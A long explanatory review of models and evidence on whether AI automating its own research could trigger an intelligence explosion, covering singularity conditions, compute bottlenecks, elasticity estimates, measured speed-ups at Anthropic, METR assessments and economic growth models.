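In the bottom row, the length of each round shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to stop the total time from growing without limit. That loop is still the fastest for a long time and completes about 12,000 rounds in 40 months.

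Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and the level has no upper bound. The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. If each round is 10% shorter than the last, growth reaches infinity at a finite date even when every round adds the same amount. But if rounds never fall below some minimum length, this can't happen as long as each gain is finite, however fast the gains grow.

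### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. Ord's simplest example is the continuous equation

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate of A is log A, which rises as A does, so growth is faster than exponential. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. But squaring A always takes about eight months, whether from 2 to 4 or from 256 to 65,536. A therefore never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of squarings can happen in any finite time.

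In Jones's equation, which uses a power of A, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Using A log A instead gives growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. Such growth is rare in continuous equations, but if rounds have a minimum length, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite at every date.

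Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels that AI has not yet reached.

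### Training runs and the minimum length of a round

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, the improvements soon run out. Running experiments and training each new model also take time.

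Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time would slow the acceleration. Training a leading system took about three months at the time. In the paper's central case, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, each training run must also take half as long, so a company needs one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in that time. The pace then doubles after about six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme explosions proportionally more. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining means that efficiency must double twice each time.

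This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. A spreadsheet model in the same analysis assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, when training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. With one set of inputs, capabilities go to infinity in 5 months if there is no retraining, 10 months if there is retraining and the first run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if that run lasts 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months, unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

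When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, no probability changed by more than 2 percentage points. But they assumed, as Forethought does, that training runs keep getting shorter as progress speeds up. Ord expects training runs to stop getting shorter at some point. If each round still improved software by the same proportion after that, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate than human researchers produced, and would later level off as software approached its ceiling.

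### What a minimum round does to the forecasts

A minimum generation time affects the extreme forecasts far more than the moderate ones. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, as they measure it, has recently doubled every three months, so three years of overall progress equals 24 doublings. If a round takes a month, fitting those doublings into a year requires a fourfold software improvement per round. Ten years of progress in four months would require 80 doublings in four rounds, or a millionfold improvement per round. The 12% chance of that outcome is hard to defend unless most of the gains need no new training run.

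Both approaches treat the acceleration as temporary, but under either one, progress could become dangerously fast without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model with a similar pattern. In it, feedback too weak to sustain itself still makes advanced AI arrive sooner, and strong feedback shortens the time between human-level and superhuman AI before increasing difficulty ends the acceleration.

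They differ more on how likely a large acceleration is. Davidson and Houlden think that once AI can do all AI research, software alone will probably compress more than three years of progress into one. Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule it out. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

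## Whether computing power and other inputs hold research back

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, extra AI labour always adds to research effort, even though the stock of chips never grows. In a real laboratory, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The amount they would speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

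### A ceiling on research effort

Economists often represent this trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. If K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI, research effort F is

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When γ and σ are both 0.5, the function simplifies to F = 2KL/(K+L). If computing power K and labour L both start at 1, research effort F is also 1. With K fixed, raising L to 9 raises F to 1.8, and raising L to 99 raises it to 1.98. Unlimited labour could therefore at most double research effort.

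The table gives research effort for other values of σ, again with equal weights and with K fixed at 1.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |

When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which is the form Davidson and Houlden assumed.

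Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for a software intelligence explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1. If σ is 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which equals Davidson and Houlden's threshold of 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and software can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

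A high ceiling would still allow very fast progress for a while. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these values imply a ceiling of about 2 to 100 times the current pace. Sceptics at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing.

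### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data set has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and only DeepMind's figures cover the whole period.

Their method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research it wants to do. If w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computing power, the cheapest mix satisfies

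ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line that relates computing power per employee to relative prices. If the price of computing power halves while wages stay the same, a company with σ equal to 1 doubles its computing power per employee, which leaves the split of its budget unchanged. A larger increase means σ is above 1, and a smaller one means σ is below 1.

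Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies increased their use of it by an even larger proportion. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, labour can readily replace computing power, and a limited supply of computing power does not put a ceiling on research effort.

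They then changed one input, assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, a possibility Eth and Davidson had conceded. The number of such experiments a company can run is its research computing power divided by the computing power of its training runs, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. As training runs grow, each useful experiment needs more computing power. Better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments, because they improve the experiment and the leading model in the same proportion.

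This change reverses the price trend. Training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still put a growing share of their budgets into computing power, as they would if extra staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore imply a ceiling at the current level of effort under this assumption, but no ceiling under the earlier one.

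The first estimate varies more across Whitfill and Wu's checks than their description of the results as qualitatively similar suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only the years from 2020. It falls to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate computing prices differently, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be about 300 times current effort. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

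The data are weak for both versions. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. For research computing power, Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit of the second version is partly automatic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that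 it did.

Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate if the first version were correct. The estimate did change, which favours the second version, but data quality favours the first. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that more analysis of company budgets is unlikely to resolve this. They show how much depends on σ even when there is no ceiling. From OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, they estimate continuously compounded growth rates of 130% for computing power, 85% for staff and 110% for software efficiency. Computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so research effort grew by about 115% and r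 is slightly below 1. If σ is 1 and computing power stops growing, only labour's one-third share still contributes, and the effective return falls to about 0.3. The same threefold cut also brings all their other central estimates for AI software below 1.

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much each group improves software. They also want to test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still help in large ones, and to separate gains from better data from gains from better algorithms. They do not expect these tests to settle everything, because testing an algorithm at the scale of the leading models takes as much computing power as training one of those models, which few organisations can afford.

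Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

Doubling labour may be too small a change to reveal much about σ, however. With equal weights, doubling it alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. A hundredfold increase doubles effort if σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 30 if σ is 2. Experiments with AI labour look more promising because a company can multiply it a hundredfold without hiring anyone.

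### Improvements that only help at scale

Computing power may also limit how much a better algorithm helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced newer components of a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested, including the Transformer itself, made training about 8 times as efficient, though multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 22 times. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total stayed below 100 times.

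Much of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that become more valuable as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. The Transformer was 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. Extrapolating both networks' results to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. With the smaller improvements, the total efficiency gain is a factor of 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the gain over the whole period could be as little as a factor of 20, which is less than hardware improved in a decade.

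The large figures rely on a long extrapolation, because the biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and leading models in 2023 had thousands of times as many. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But if the pattern holds, much of what researchers record as better software needed larger training runs to take effect. In that case, the usual measure can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger models built to the same design appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers.

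Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how such gains could stall:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is the computing power used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until T grows. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips could therefore keep inventing better algorithms without increasing capability.

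A more hopeful explanation is that developers found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have larger runs. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The two explanations are hard to separate using the historical record, because the leading developers' computing power kept growing throughout.

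### Data and tasks that still need people

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues reply that progress in data covers different activities. Filtering the text for pretraining looks like a one-time gain, but AI could help produce data for later stages of training, such as practice problems and simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill agree that software progress could accelerate even if most of it came from data, provided that AI can make the improvements.

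Data from the outside world may be harder to produce. In the discussion of Davidson's post, one reader argued that skill requires experience, so an AI that improved itself very quickly might still be a novice in fields with few records to learn from. Davidson answered that the feedback loop requires only experience in AI research, which AI systems can generate in parallel on their own chips. If he is right, AI research could accelerate before AI masters chemistry or medicine.

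People become the scarce input if AI can do most research tasks but not all of them. The economist Benjamin Jones made this point in a 2025 paper on AI in research and development, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the computing power that runs AI researchers grows much faster than human labour, each increase in computing power adds less to research. In the substitution function, if human tasks have a weight of 10% and the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work is 0.5, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort at most tenfold.

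The parts of an AI system that AI cannot improve can also limit progress. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it cut the cost of that process to nothing, training would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" because progress would speed up and then stall. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less in designing new types of network. The evidence on AI's weaknesses in research is mixed. They cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

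The shortage of human labour would end once AI could do every research task, while the shortage of computing power for experiments would remain.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson doubts that elasticities from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists typically estimated them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas full automation could multiply research labour many thousandfold. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working, and AI systems doing research at high speed might reorganise their work within days. In addition, the estimates measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best.

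Like Eth and Davidson, he also expects abundant labour to choose and design experiments better, and better software to reduce the computing power each one needs. If experiments of a fixed size remain useful, both inputs to research effort grow with software efficiency, and the ceiling disappears whatever the value of σ.

The ceiling returns if useful experiments must grow with the leading models. Davidson cites the past decade as evidence that they need not. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of possible experiments near the largest scale has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. One reader objected that individual companies may not have faced this fall. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its training budget for 500 runs a thousandth of the size. Davidson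 thought companies had expanded their training runs faster than their total computing power, but he was not confident.

Another reader pointed out that computing power for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, and research labour by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were low, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Davidson accepted this as good evidence against a low σ between labour and computing power, but thought it much weaker if the relevant input is the number of large experiments, which has changed far less. The historical argument therefore depends on which input is used, the same choice that reversed Whitfill and Wu's estimate.

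Davidson guessed that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of computing power would therefore make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But the function he used implies an earlier effect. With a thousand times the labour and equal weights, research effort is 32 times its starting level if σ is 1, but only 10 times if σ is 0.83. In a post he said he had put together quickly, he gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, which would be about five years of progress at the recent pace.

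## How strong the feedback loop is now

Much of the argument so far concerns labs where AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback loop is today, while people and AI share the work. They tentatively concluded that it is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

### A condition with three terms

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. With training compute fixed, the acceleration sustains itself if

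return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity. The first is r, which they put at about 1.

For the third term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rise by about the same number of points each time training compute doubles, so they define capability as the exponential of the score. The elasticity is then about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, although the evidence that some algorithms help only in large training runs casts doubt on this. The choice of scale does not affect the result, because another scale would change the second and third terms in opposite directions.

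They found almost no evidence on the second term, so they solved for the value it would need to meet the condition. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra index point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained by doubling algorithmic efficiency would roughly double research effort. With an r of 1, this is just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer.

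### What a fourfold gain implies

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at that time. For the recent figure, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen gains of 9% multiply to about four, so each point added about 9%, well short of 15%. The calculation is slightly mismatched because it combines the productivity gain for Mythos Preview with the score for Opus 4.8.

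The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold only for a threefold yearly gain, but their formula is easy to apply to the other estimates under the same assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in effort needed per index point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 19-fold |
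| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, the threshold falls to about 7% and the reported gain exceeds it. The same is true for any yearly improvement above about sevenfold. But the reported gain falls short again if research effort has been growing by more than about 3.7-fold a year, which is possible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

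The 9% figure has a bigger problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research effort, because effort also includes computing power for experiments. With the one-third weight for labour used earlier and an elasticity of substitution of 1, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per index point. That percentage is below every threshold in the table, including the one for tenfold progress.

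They also describe a second way to estimate the missing term, which is to multiply the percentage of extra AI researchers that an index point is worth by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Older studies imply that a point is worth 15–30% more AI researchers. Even at 30%, running them would have to take up half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, or a quarter to reach 7%. Companies do not publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The 15–30% range is also weakly supported, since it combines two studies of different tasks and generations of models.

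Both methods therefore suggest that the feedback loop is below the threshold. But the 9% is an average since February 2025, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

### Doubts about self-reported gains

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters, and newer surveys do not remove it.

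In METR's May 2026 survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2–4% per point. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was about four times the output with Mythos Preview. They may have had better models and more suitable work than METR's respondents, but they were also judging their own employer's product.

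Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

The amount of code engineers merge can be measured without asking for their opinions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, considers what such a rise implies if every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold rise therefore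 means that coding had taken up at least seven eighths of the time, that AI also sped up the other work, or that the extra code is worth less.

The last explanation is probably part of the answer. Redwood Research guessed in a 2025 post that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Some of the extra code also has to wait for human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

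### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does, using an automation index introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

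The index measures how much of the work AI does, which is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if supervision takes a lot of time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

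A more direct approach is to look for a change in the pace of progress. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). About six weeks later, in November 2026, METR published its estimate of 1.9 times, which relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

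METR's estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

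METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The 15% threshold happens to require the same 12-fold gain over 16 index points. But the staff estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and the internal model presumably scores well above Opus 4.8, which would raise the required gain.

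The measured pace provides a rough check on these reports. Suppose that software accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress and that AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. AI would then have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast, far below 12. But if labour had a weight of one third, a 12-fold gain in labour would increase research effort only 2.3-fold, which is close to that figure. The match is partly luck, since few staff can have had the best model for the whole year. Still, AI could have helped individual researchers a great deal while speeding up the company's progress only modestly.

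Naam found slow progress on research tasks at OpenAI, which suggests a weaker feedback loop than METR's figures do. Both could be right, because Naam's figures are about what AI can do on particular tasks, while METR's are about a company's overall progress.

Anthropic and METR have also disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November and said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

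None of this establishes that the acceleration can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that heavy investment can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak, while a loop just strong enough to sustain itself may at first look like ordinary acceleration. It also shows why data from one company may not be enough to tell whether the loop is self-sustaining. If there are two identical laboratories, and each unit of improvement at one leads to another 0.7 units there and, through shared ideas and tools, 0.4 units at the other, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they generate 1.1 units for every one they start with.

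### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

METR's finding applies mainly to well-specified tasks, so the acceleration may be limited to narrow capabilities. But the feedback loop requires only the capabilities that help AI improve algorithms.

In their model, whether broad capabilities accelerate also depends on how much of each gain in algorithms carries over to them. Suppose the total elasticity of algorithmic progress is 1.1, just above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. If the carry-over to broad capabilities weakens by 0.2% with every 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, the elasticity for broad capabilities is 1.1 minus 0.2, or 0.9. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate while growth in broad capabilities slowed. This could happen if broad capabilities need data that better algorithms cannot replace.

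Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow acceleration could extend beyond AI research to much of mathematics and programming, yet miss the parts of AI research that are hard to check. According to recent system cards, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fails at complex debugging. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about 50% for the models of 2025. This suggests that research judgement is improving too. A narrow system might also discover a way to learn from far less data, which would quickly improve broad capabilities.

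Even a narrow acceleration may be temporary. In the earlier example, two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. At the start, making that process 1% more efficient makes training about 0.5% more efficient. Once the process is nine times as efficient, another 1% improvement makes training only about 0.1% more efficient, so a loop that began above the threshold can fall below it. Limits on how far a process can improve have the same effect. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of what the chips can deliver, better code can at most double the model's speed.

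A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues shows what such a stall might look like. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People paid about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task that many people had already optimised, so a better model or a less optimised task could give a different result.

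### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that would narrow these uncertainties and that companies could feasibly share:

- The computing power used to train models since 2024, which would improve estimates of how fast algorithms advance.
- Research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. For the last of these they found no data at all.
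- The share of technical advances that AI produces, and its performance on real training problems.
- Randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

The trials would be the most useful because they would measure the term missing from the calibration. Existing surveys compare using AI with not using it, but the threshold concerns the gain from one model to the next.

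Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether human oversight can keep pace. Anthropic has measured some of this. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of its research compute went to safety work. But the calibration requires knowing how compute is split between experiments and running AI researchers.

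Public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it. Access for outside evaluators only partly solves this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but its analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders cannot check it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this limit on outside scrutiny, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

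## Hardware, investment and automation across the economy

The calculations so far mostly hold computing power fixed. But AI could also design better chips, run the factories that make them and earn the money to buy more of them. These feedback loops are slower than the software loop, but they could sustain an acceleration even if better software alone could not.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from around 2001, added machines that can replace workers to a standard growth model. Output depends on labour, computers and all other capital, and technology improves at a rate set outside the model. The growth rate of output is

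g = (a + s_L n + s_M p) / (1 − s_K − s_M)

Here, a is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponents s_L, s_K and s_M are the elasticities of output with respect to labour, other capital and computers. The denominator accounts for reinvestment, since part of any extra output goes into more capital and computers, which raise output again.

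Hanson chose cautious values, setting the elasticities at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, with general technology growing by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. Output then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do every job, labour's elasticity of 0.25 moves to computers, growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If customers still want people for some services, so that human labour keeps an elasticity of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

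This growth is fast but steady, because technology improves at a fixed pace. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering labour's elasticity from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and the growth rate keeps rising. Machines need to take over only about 4% of labour's contribution to reach this threshold, mainly because the chosen values start the economy close to it. Hanson preferred to base his conclusions on the version with a fixed pace of technological improvement.

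He also cited his own extrapolation from economic history, whose median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That has not happened, though he had warned that the prediction was very uncertain.

### Steady, accelerating and infinite growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones asked when automation would make growth rates rise. They distinguished a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

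Automating all production while technology keeps improving gives a Type I explosion. Output is then technology times the stock of machines. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines initially produces 30 cents of output a year, the economy invests 30% of its output, machines wear out at 5% a year and technology improves by 2% a year. Output initially grows by 6% a year. Once technology has doubled, output grows by 15% a year, and after another doubling by 33%. But at 2% a year each doubling of technology takes 35 years, so a Type I explosion can be slow.

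A Type II explosion can occur when AI also does research, and it does not require full automation. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and AI can make up for scarce human labour with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the condition is

f_A / ((1−α) β_A) > 1

The subscript A here stands for technology in general rather than AI software. f_A is the share of research tasks that AI does, and α is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over production. If machines do half of all production tasks and half of all research tasks, and β_A is 0.5, the left side is 2 and growth explodes. But Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of 0.25 for the US economy, which implies a β_A of 4 if λ is 1. The left side is then 0.25, and automating all research tasks would raise it only to 0.5.

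Aghion and colleagues regard an elasticity of substitution below 1 as the natural case. Automating a fixed share of tasks then gives a one-time gain, because the tasks left to people limit total output. Even complete automation might not cause explosive growth if an essential process is hard to improve. Computers had become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War without speeding up economic growth, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room to improve power plants. To cause explosive growth, a superintelligent system would therefore have to raise the productivity of physical work too, for instance by speeding up research on it.

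They also describe an incentive problem. Suppose each innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs human researchers. If AI makes new products arrive almost immediately, each one becomes obsolete before it can earn back its development costs. Companies would then stop paying for the human step, and growth would fade.

### Three feedback loops with different delays

Research has weak returns in technology generally, but it has had strong returns in computer hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore added two hardware loops to the software loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The odds in the table are their judgements of how likely each loop is to accelerate by itself once AI has fully automated it. The last column gives their estimate of how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

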